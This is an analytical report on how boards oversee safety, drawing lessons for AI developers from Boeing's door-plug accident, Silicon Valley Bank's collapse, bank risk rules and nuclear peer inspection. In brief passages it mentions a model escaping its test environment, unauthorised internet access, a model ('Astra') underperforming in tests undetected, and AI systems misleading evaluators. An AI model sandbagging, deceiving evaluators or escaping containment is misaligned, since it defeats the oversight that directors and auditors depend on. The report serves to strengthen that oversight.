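|---|---|---|
| In-Service Safety Report | Recent incidents, Boeing's response and the causes it had identified | Meant to alert directors to significant events within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Risk Register Report | Risks such as poor record-keeping and debris left in aircraft, with measurements and planned fixes | At committee meetings |
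| Implementation Report | Progress on safety management, including concerns raised through the staff reporting channel | At committee meetings |
| Special Attention Report | Subjects needing the committee's attention, such as repairs of earlier defects | At committee meetings |
| Global Aerospace Safety Update | Safety initiatives, presented by the chief aerospace safety officer | To the full board, twice a year |
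| Compliance Risk Management Report | The main legal risks and efforts to reduce them | To the audit committee, every year |

The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks. Its members were independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering, manufacturing or aviation. The full board also began discussing safety at every meeting. Management still wrote most of what directors read, but directors also saw some internal audit findings and heard about regulators' actions.

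### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) flew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory near Seattle from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Workers removed four bolts to open the door plug and replace the rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and no inspector checked their work. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs.

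The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, published its final report in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the workers who had to follow the company's procedure for removing parts, and referred to "systemic nonconformance issues". An audit by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had already identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and Spirit.

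In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened before the accident, on the orders of Congress, reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems protected employees from retaliation. The month before the accident, the Aerospace Safety Committee had learned that staff were raising fewer concerns through Boeing's reporting channel than in 2022. Given the panel's findings, that decline is weak evidence that safety had improved.

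Directors reacted much faster than in 2018. The committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week, and some of its members carried out a planned inspection of the factory on January 18.

### Why the second lawsuit failed

Shareholders sued again, and 95 pages of their complaint consisted of warnings from the board's papers. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. The shareholders had to show that most directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and she found no facts from which to infer bad faith.

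Many of the warnings concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others, such as debris left in aircraft, had not been shown to be connected to the door plug. Directors had also read that noncompliance in certifying completed work had stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023, despite new training and other fixes. Zurn treated this as a continuing problem that management was working on, which did not oblige the board to step in. Boeing's lawyers had argued that the term "red flag" would lose its meaning if it covered every problem.

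The most revealing warning concerned records of removed parts, which were missing in the door-plug case. According to a later plea agreement, the FAA had taken "numerous formal or informal actions" over Boeing's policy on removing parts since 2019. Directors had read in annual reports that the FAA had sent notices of formal action, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about. A list of what each notice was about and whether Boeing had fixed the problem might have led a director to ask about removals well before the accident.

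The lack of detail helped the directors legally, which gives boards an incentive to prefer vague reports. The duty to monitor partly limits this incentive, because directors who deliberately stay uninformed are acting in bad faith. But it offers little remedy when a board honestly accepts summaries that are too general.

The committee almost certainly improved Boeing's response to an accident. It is harder to tell whether the committee made accidents less likely, because nobody can count the ones it may have prevented. Directors could not have found the four missing bolts, whose removal nobody had recorded, but they could have pressed management about problems that persisted after repeated fixes. A safety committee at an AI developer should probably ask for a list of unresolved findings, with the date staff first raised each one. At OpenAI in June 2026, such a list might have included the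 disallowed internet access that staff had noticed in late May.

Boeing's directors still face a separate federal lawsuit over alleged misstatements about the company's safety oversight. Parts of the suit survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. AI developers that praise their safety committees in securities filings could face similar claims.

### How far the duty reaches AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pass the first Caremark test easily, because both have board committees and written procedures for telling directors about safety. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. The requirement would matter most at developers whose boards have no such committee. Boeing's experience suggests that lawmakers should also specify what safety information the committee must receive.

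Directors are more likely to be held liable for ignoring red flags, but mainly where a law already governs the risk. Aircraft and food are heavily regulated, so a warning to the board of a company in those industries often concerns a possible violation of the law. Courts are very reluctant to hold directors liable for business risk alone. Suppose directors learn that a model succeeded at eleven of twenty simulated break-ins, just below the warning level, and allow its release. If a criminal later uses the model to attack a hospital, a court would probably treat the release as a business judgement, however bad it looked in hindsight.

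New AI statutes are changing this. California now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so directors who read in a memo that staff had skipped a safeguard required by the framework would be on notice of a breach of the law. If the framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI said its own was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the directors would have a defence much like that of Caremark's directors, who had relied on advice that the contracts were lawful.

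Gadinis (2026) argues that product liability can also give rise to a board's duty to monitor safety. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. In Gadinis's view, a verdict like this makes consumer safety "mission-critical" and triggers the duty to monitor it. He applies the same reasoning to *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their teenage son's suicide.

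His argument is a persuasive reason for boards to have a reporting system on harm to users. It is less certain to succeed as a red-flag claim, because Zurn looked for warnings of clear legal violations, and whether a product's design is negligent is usually open to dispute until a jury decides. It also does little to address dangers that have not yet injured anyone, which developers' safety frameworks mainly cover.

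Very few of these claims reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog in September 2026 that an $8 billion case over how Meta's directors and officers oversaw users' privacy was perhaps the first of this kind to go to trial against a public company director. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day. For most boards, the practical threat is an expensive settlement and the publication of embarrassing documents.

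AI may also mislead the people who monitor it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* warns that self-improving systems could influence evaluators and auditors, misrepresent their capabilities or change faster than anyone can review them. Allen accepted that even a well-designed reporting system will sometimes fail, so directors would probably not be liable if a model deceived them. Their defence would be weaker if they had read that the model could underperform in tests without being detected, as OpenAI reported of Astra, and still did not ask for other evidence.

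Directors have a right to rely on management's reports. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen asked on the Columbia Law School blog in October 2026 whether that right covers reports prepared with AI. At an AI developer, the model that helps write a safety report could be the same one the report assesses, so directors should at least ask who checked the report.

### Public benefit and the people who can sue

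Public benefit status gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Delaware law requires them to balance profit against other interests, but this obligation does not create a duty to members of the public. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue the company, but could not sue its directors for failing to strike that balance.

Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, this is far less than the roughly $150 billion that investors might need to defend the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But many of those shareholders will care more about returns than about safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic, is named after the tendency of companies with a social purpose to drift towards profit. Shareholder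 lawsuits are an unreliable protection against this drift because the shareholders who can sue may benefit from it.

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors. If Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, neglected their duties, it would normally be up to the state attorneys general to act. Most of the other directors also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation, and its shareholders could sue them in that role.

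### Why minutes matter

Before suing, shareholders can use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect company records. They must have a proper purpose, and if they want to investigate wrongdoing, they must also have some credible evidence of it. Shareholders used this right before both Boeing lawsuits, and much of what outsiders know about the board's safety briefings comes from the documents they obtained.

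Gaps in these records can be as damaging as anything in them, because if a company has handed over its board papers and none mentions a discussion of safety, a judge may infer that there was none. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) conclude from Blue Bell's case that boards must adequately document their deliberations and their responses to problems. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, describe the board record as both the shareholders' main weapon and the company's main shield. In the second Boeing case, the papers that supplied the alleged red flags also showed management trying to fix the problems.

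Minutes have become more important since Delaware amended Section 220 in March 2025. Shareholders are now normally limited to inspecting formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board, and emails are much harder to obtain. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, shareholders would probably not see the screenshots that Ilya Sutskever sent to three directors unless a court counted them as board materials. But if a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

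In the example of the simulated break-ins, the minutes might read, "The committee received an update on cybersecurity testing." This would help neither the directors nor anyone reviewing their work. A better entry would record that a member asked why three of the twenty runs had failed, and that management agreed to repeat them before launch. If management never repeated them, the entry could help shareholders who sued. But it would also show that the director had understood the evidence and asked the right question, and it would give the committee something to follow up at its next meeting.

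## Banks: risk committees, risk officers and security reports

Delaware's courts leave directors largely free to decide how they monitor safety. US bank regulators prescribe much more, including who can chair a large bank's risk committee, how often it meets and which executive must report to it. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a risk committee that met often, but after the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, concluded that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks.

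### What the rules require

The strictest rules cover bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), each must have a risk committee that reports directly to the board, meets at least quarterly and keeps full records, including of its risk decisions. Under the same rules, at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, and the chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. Overseeing risk must also be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", in the words of a parallel rule for savings and loan companies.

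The company must also have a chief risk officer, who reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. If the chief executive dismisses a warning, directors can still hear it from the officer. The officer tells the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in how the company manages them, and sends it a report at least every quarter. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, so a bonus tied only to profits would be hard to justify.

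These rules, and a lighter set for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, were still on the books in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR Part 252*. They do not apply to AI developers, but they make a useful checklist:

| Bank rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A committee with an outside chair | Yes, under Zico Kolter, a university professor | The two members named in October 2026 were both outside directors |
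| A member with relevant experience | Yes, Kolter and Paul Christiano | Neither member made his career in AI research |
| Quarterly meetings with full records | Not public | Not public |
| A risk officer who reports to the committee | The framework relies on the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair executives appoint | The Responsible Scaling Officer sends reports to the board but also helps to decide on releases |

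The developers differ most from banks in the last row. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer partly fits the role of risk officer as Campos and colleagues define it, but is also one of the people a risk officer would challenge, because someone who shares responsibility for a release has a reason to defend it.

### What SVB's directors heard about interest rates

SVB served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more.

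The bank measured this risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect its income over the next year or so. The other estimated how it would affect the long-term value of everything the bank owned, minus everything it owed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the board's risk appetite statement, which set limits on the risks the bank could take, included only the short-term measure. SVB had exceeded its limit on the long-term measure on and off since 2017. The risk committee heard about these breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

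In April 2022, SVB dealt with the breach by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. This made the long-term risk look smaller. The reviewers called the change "poorly supported" and pointed out that the bank's actual risk had not changed.

A hypothetical bank with $100 billion in bonds and $90 billion in deposits has $10 billion in equity. If its bonds have a duration of five years, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts their value by about 5%, or $5 billion. Deposits also have a duration. The longer customers leave money in accounts that pay little, the more the bank gains when rates rise, which offsets part of its loss on the bonds.

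| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Net loss | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 41% |
| 3 years | $5.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.3 billion | 23% |

If the bank's limit is 30% of equity, the new assumption ends the breach even though the bank still has the same bonds and customers. A director who saw only the second row would think management had fixed the problem.

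AI developers can do the same thing by changing a test or the wording of a threshold. Some changes are improvements, since tests go out of date. Directors can protect themselves by asking for the reason for each change and for results under both the old and new methods.

### What they heard about cash

A bank also needs enough cash to pay customers who want their money back. SVB tested this by modelling a crisis, and the Federal Reserve found that the bank repeatedly failed its own tests from July 2022. At the end of August the model showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days, and at the end of September about $23 billion over 90 days.

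Management called the 30-day gap "operational", which suggested a problem with paperwork more than a shortage of cash, and supervisors accepted the term. In October, management changed two assumptions and reduced the modelled need for cash by about $13 billion. The board's papers did not properly highlight the problem until November, four months after the first failed test.

The papers for January and February 2023 contained more detail, but nothing in them suggested that directors were giving more thought to the restructuring that SVB announced on March 8. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on March 9, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day.

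The risk committee more than doubled its meetings to 18 in the year the company's chief risk officer left, Banking Dive reported, citing the company's proxy statement. That is more than four times the legal minimum, so a rule requiring more meetings would have done little. The directors needed to see the results of the failed stress tests in July, with the size of the shortfall and an explanation of what "operational" meant.

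The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in about six weeks. They had not supervised SVB themselves, but their employer had, which gave them some reason to blame the bank. However, the review is also very critical of the supervisors. The reviewers relied on records and on interviews with Federal Reserve staff, so directors may have heard more in conversation than their papers show. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly found that management had emphasised growth without putting the necessary controls in place.

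Better briefings might not have saved SVB, because its risk committee already knew about the interest-rate breaches. The Federal Reserve says the board put short-term profits ahead of managing risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. They often do, but that is a reason for a board to slow growth or hire risk staff earlier. The same reasoning applies at least as much to AI developers, whose products and workforces have also grown very quickly.

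### Eight months without a chief risk officer

SVB's chief risk officer left in April 2022, after the chief executive and supervisors had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The replacement did not arrive until December. The rules had created the post to warn directors, and it was vacant during the months when SVB was failing its stress tests. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department in the meantime. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation, but chose not to because the bank was looking for someone.

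The arrangement had not worked well before the vacancy either. In a letter to SVB's board dated May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator reported that the risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer. The risk and audit committees also relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer's and chief auditor's performance. This defeats much of the purpose of a double reporting line, because officers have less reason to contradict the person who appraises them. OpenAI has promised its committee regular contact with safety staff, and SVB's experience is a good reason for the committee to hold some of those conversations without executives present and to contribute to the staff's appraisals.

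When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (problems that supervisors had told it to fix), about three times as many as similar banks. According to the San Francisco letter, reports to the audit committee lacked a full analysis of outstanding problems, plans for dealing with overdue ones, and discussion of bad audit results. The committee had not told the auditors what it needed. Reports to the risk committee didn't explain why the bank should or shouldn't accept each risk. An AI developer's board could ask for that explanation before a launch.

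### Directors with too much to read

Boards can also fail because they receive too much material. US bank supervisors had issued many letters that assigned tasks to directors. McKinsey's *It's time for US bank boards to reassess their effectiveness* counts over 170 expectations. Many of them brought routine material to the board, which left directors less time for strategy and serious risks.

In response, the Federal Reserve (2017) proposed guidance that would separate the board's duties from those of senior management. It issued the final version, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), in February 2021, for companies with at least $100 billion in assets. At the same time, it reviewed 27 older letters, revising 12, making nine inactive and keeping six unchanged, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). Some of the letters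 had set expectations that did not fit a board's core responsibilities, according to the text reproduced by RegAlert.

The National Law Review's *Beware of Downhill Flow of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) lists the five attributes of an effective board that the guidance describes. The most relevant one here is that directors tell management what information they need. This can be hard because a new director may not know what a useful report would look like. But if directors never ask, managers will either send everything or decide for themselves what to send.

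The guidance still expected boards to ask difficult questions. Supervisors applied it in 2022 when they criticised SVB's directors, partly for failing to challenge the limited reports they received.

At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report would take a director more than six hours to read. Some directors should read all of it. The rest need a summary of a few pages that lists any limit the company has exceeded, any method it has changed since the last report and any finding it has failed to fix on time, with references to the full text. SVB's directors could have learned of the interest-rate breaches and the failed stress tests from such a summary.

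### Written reports on security

New York's cybersecurity regulation sets more specific security rules for banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. The chief information security officer, who is in charge of protecting a company's systems and data, must report to the board in writing at least once a year. The report covers material risks, how well the security programme is working, serious incidents during the period and plans to fix important weaknesses. The officer must also promptly report material issues, such as a major breach, to the board or senior officers. Because the officer may tell only senior officers, directors who want to hear about a breach themselves should ask the officer to tell them.

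The rule has advantages over OpenAI's promise of "periodic briefings" on security. It makes a particular specialist responsible for the report and specifies what the report must contain. Because the report is written, directors can also compare it with the next one.

A similar rule might not have been enough before the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's leaders did not know the significance of what some staff had already noticed. A security chief can report a problem promptly only if staff pass it on, so the company would also have needed a rule that staff tell the security chief the same day if any model escapes its test environment.

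Investors get much less information than directors, and can learn that a company briefs its board without learning whether the briefings are any good. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, adopted a rule in July 2023 on what they must disclose about cybersecurity. A company must describe in its annual report how its board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible and explain how directors learn about the risks. It must also disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC had proposed requiring companies to disclose how often directors discussed cybersecurity and whether any of them had expertise in it, but dropped both requirements.

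The SEC's rule also concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. The theft of a model's weights would clearly count. A finding that the model could help criminals break into other companies' networks probably would not count, although it might matter more to the public. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and now Anthropic could close this gap by voluntarily describing, in the same part of the annual report, how their boards hear about dangerous capabilities.

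### Three lines of defence

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applies the idea to AI:

| Line | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First: takes the risk and manages it | Staff who lend and invest | Researchers who train a model and executives who release it |
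| Second: advises and challenges the first | The chief risk officer's department | A risk team that questions the case for release |
| Third: checks the other two for the board | Internal audit | Internal audit |

As Schuett explains, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and a chief auditor tells it how much it can trust that assessment. A board that hears only from the risk officer may not realise that the officer's method is flawed.

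SVB had all three lines on paper, but its internal auditors left the risk department out of their 2020 and 2021 audit plans, despite signs that the department was weak. Directors therefore had no independent opinion on the reports they relied on. The audit committee could have corrected this by asking which important departments the auditors did not plan to examine, and why.

### An internal auditor for AI safety

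Schuett proposes that every developer of the most advanced AI create an internal audit function that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Auditors would ask why the company ran some tests and not others, and whether laboratory results carry over to real use. They would attend meetings and read documents to check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only complete its formal steps. Employees could also bring concerns to them.

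In the invented example of the simulated break-ins, an auditor who removed the three faulty runs would find eleven successes in seventeen valid attempts. That is 65%, above the warning level of twelve in twenty, or 60%, so the board's summary, "below the threshold", is misleading. The auditor would need access to the test records to find this, but the calculation is simple division.

An auditor might also have helped OpenAI's board in 2022 by comparing what Sam Altman reportedly told directors about safety approvals for GPT-4 with committee records. This is ordinary audit work. Schuett is cautious about how much an internal audit function would have changed in the dispute that followed. That caution is sensible because the directors' distrust of Altman went well beyond those approvals.

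Campos and colleagues make internal audit part of a wider system for managing risk. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for keeping it within an agreed limit. The company pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A register lists each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the plan for reducing it.

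Such a register could solve part of the overload problem, because directors could see on one page whether a danger had grown faster than the protection against it. Its weakness is that it relies on a link between test scores and the probability of damage, which Campos and colleagues admit is difficult to establish with current methods. SVB's models also produced exact figures from poor assumptions. An auditor should therefore examine where the 1% comes from as well as whether the company has stayed below it.

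### Skill, independence and cost

Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that developers hire some auditors and teach them about AI, and train some AI specialists in auditing. Campos and colleagues note that most industries bring in outside specialists where their own auditors lack technical knowledge. The shortage is real, but it matters less for some audits than others, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, show by dividing the work into three levels:

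| What auditors examine | Skills they need | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and behaviour | Scarce AI expertise | Quickly |
| The systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing | More slowly |
| Decisions, escalation and board oversight | Ordinary governance auditing | Slowest |

An IT auditor could have looked for the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters by comparing a list of the company's services with a list of those the filters covered. Auditors would need much more specialised help to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities. A new audit team should probably start with systems and decisions, and leave most testing of models to outside specialists until it has the staff.

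Auditors' independence is harder to secure. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, even when the auditors formally report to the board. SVB's audit committee made such influence easier by relying on the chief executive's view of the chief auditor. Auditors hired from safety teams may end up examining controls they recently helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period first. An AI developer's board should also appoint the chief auditor, set the auditor's pay and approve any dismissal.

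Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing an audit team, though they do not estimate what one would cost. An in-house team has higher fixed costs and keeps secrets inside the company, but outsiders may trust it less. An outside firm can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information and may not understand how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, a chief auditor on the staff who hires specialists for particular jobs. Companies can change their arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo, for example, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

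The larger burden is probably staff time, because auditors need interviews and documents from the people who run the safety tests. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer that audits once a year might release three models between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to about half that interval, so reviewing every launch this way would overburden staff and auditors. Annual audits of decision-making, automatic checks on important safeguards and a rapid review after a serious incident would be more manageable.

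Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so the studies do not establish how much difference auditors make. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, because hardly any have tried internal audit.

When Schuett wrote, no developer of the most advanced AI seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that independent checks covered how companies govern themselves, as well as particular models and security certificates. Microsoft's commitment to "independent internal audit" is the closest published example. Anthropic has a team that looks for ways its alignment methods could fail, an annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and some outside review of its Risk Reports. None of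 these gives directors a permanent staff who can investigate any part of the company on their behalf.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes the company more likely to build an internal audit team, if it doesn't already have one. Internal auditors traditionally concentrate on finance, so the team could spend years on revenue and spending without reviewing a safety evaluation. The audit committee approves the team's annual plan, and could include a review of one safeguard and one recent release decision in the first plan.

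## Nuclear power: peer inspection and independent safety review

An internal auditor can be independent of the managers under review but still works for the company. The leaders of a US nuclear operator also hear about safety from government inspectors and engineers from other operators, so its directors can compare these accounts with management's. Even so, in March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a deep hole in the reactor's lid, years after the first warnings of such damage.

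### Three outside views of a plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at each plant to check that the operator follows federal rules. Operators also have their own nuclear safety review board, whose members are usually senior specialists who don't run the plant. It is not a board of directors. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, calls it an "independent, high-level oversight body".

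The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every US nuclear operator is a member. Operators pay for INPO, and their chief executives make up most of its board.

| | NRC | Safety review board | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewers are | Government inspectors, some based at the plant | Specialists outside the plant's line of command | INPO staff and engineers from other operators |
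| What they look for | Breaches of federal rules | Safety problems that plant managers have missed or tolerated | Performance below the industry's own standards, which often exceed the legal ones |
| Who gets the results | The operator and, in most cases, the public | The operator | The operator and its insurer; other chief executives learn the grade |
| What they can do | Order a shutdown | Advise | Grade the plant and put pressure on its leaders |

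### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO describes its methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its teams visit each plant about every two years. A full peer review takes 18 to 25 specialists. The next visit is smaller, starting with a team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant's performance calls for it.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes a typical full INPO inspection at that time. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that inspection only and could not come from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors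 watched control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and the way staff corrected mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want operators to aim only to satisfy the items listed.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15%, or roughly seven to ten of the 66 sites, had a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

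The inspectors present their results to the operator's chief executive at an exit meeting. They also discuss the plant's safety culture and share impressions, which INPO calls "often intuitive", of problems that have not yet affected performance. AI developers could benefit from a similar meeting, because testers could raise suspicions that don't fit in a results table. In the example of the simulated break-ins, the tester could use it to report the suspicion that another week would take the model past the warning level.

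Between visits, INPO sends a written summary of performance to plant leaders twice a quarter and to corporate leaders once a quarter, so they do not have to wait two years for a warning that a plant's performance is declining. INPO also evaluates each operator's head office every six years, because decisions there affect safety at all the operator's plants.

### What the directors receive

INPO's process centres on chief executives. INPO briefs an operator's board if the board invites it, so directors who never ask might hear about a bad grade only from the executive responsible for it.

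Constellation's *Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* shows how a board can close this gap. Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, has a board committee that deals only with nuclear operations. Under the charter, members review the results of major NRC and INPO inspections and compare Constellation's plants with the rest of the industry. They receive "all minutes and reports" of the company's safety review boards and meet periodically with the chair or members of those boards. They also visit plants, sometimes with directors from outside the committee.

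The word "all" means that executives cannot choose which minutes the directors see. OpenAI's promise of regular contact with "representatives" of its safety teams does not rule out executives choosing whom the directors meet.

A review board can become too comfortable with the managers it reviews. The *FPL Nuclear Operations Audit*, by Florida's utility regulator, the Florida Public Service Commission, covered 2017 to 2023 and included NextEra's review board, the Company Nuclear Review Board. Directors also need some training to use all this material, and INPO runs a course with Emory University for new directors of nuclear utilities.

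### Why operators take the grades seriously

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was "always clear about what is going on" at his company's two nuclear units, but less clear about its coal units.

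Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, also charges less to insure plants with better grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none had tried by 2011.

If an operator ignores its findings, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the company's directors, and finally suspend the operator's membership. INPO has also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, mostly in its early years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

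INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees were asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance and advanced AI, appears to refer to the same case when it says that INPO brought down an owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

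On either account, peer pressure was not enough. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for more than two years before the regulator closed it. INPO's criticism of the restart plan carried weight because the plant could not reopen without the regulator's consent.

### Why the reports are confidential

INPO depends on plant staff speaking frankly to inspectors, and believes they would stop if outsiders could use their words against the company. Members must not share INPO's reports outside their organisations, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. INPO shares useful lessons with other operators after removing the plant's name. It must also make sure the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules, though the operator gets the first chance to report it.

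Some of these secret results have become public. The union IBEW Local 97 (2021) told members in its newsletter that 20 evaluators had just spent two weeks at their plant and found five strengths and two areas for improvement, and that the plant had a grade of 2.

Confidentiality prevents the public from checking whether an inspection was any good. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. US plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from 1998 that credits INPO with part of the improvement. But operators also gained experience and faced stricter regulation over the same years, so nobody can say precisely how much INPO contributed.

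Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer NRC inspections. That plan seems risky, given how much INPO needed the regulator at Peach Bottom.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in reactors like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which can corrode steel if it leaks. On March 5, 2002, workers repairing cracks in a nozzle on the reactor's lid found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. It went through more than six and a half inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which wasn't designed for this purpose, still held back the pressure inside the reactor. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says the workers found the cavity "by chance".

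The industry and the NRC had considered this danger in 1993, almost a decade earlier, and concluded that severe corrosion of a reactor lid was unlikely because someone would notice a leaking nozzle first, according to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* brochure. That conclusion was reasonable only if whoever noticed a leak understood it and acted.

During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, two years before the discovery, a resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid. The reactor went back into operation anyway. Anyone who believed the 1993 conclusion that severe corrosion was very unlikely could have taken the deposits for a cleaning problem.

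In 2001 the NRC asked operators to inspect their reactors for cracked nozzles. Its staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for the inspection but dropped it, and the plant ran until February 2002. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which opposes nuclear power, attacked that decision in its *Davis-Besse* presentation and accused the operator, FirstEnergy, of "deliberate neglect". The dropped order is still a serious point against the regulator, because an earlier inspection might have found the hole months sooner.

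The other two layers are harder to judge because INPO doesn't publish its reports and a safety review board's minutes normally stay inside the company. Outsiders can't readily tell what either had told FirstEnergy's executives and directors about the deposits. They may have missed the problem or raised it without effect. A board of directors would need to know which, because a missed problem calls for better inspectors, while an ignored warning calls for different managers.

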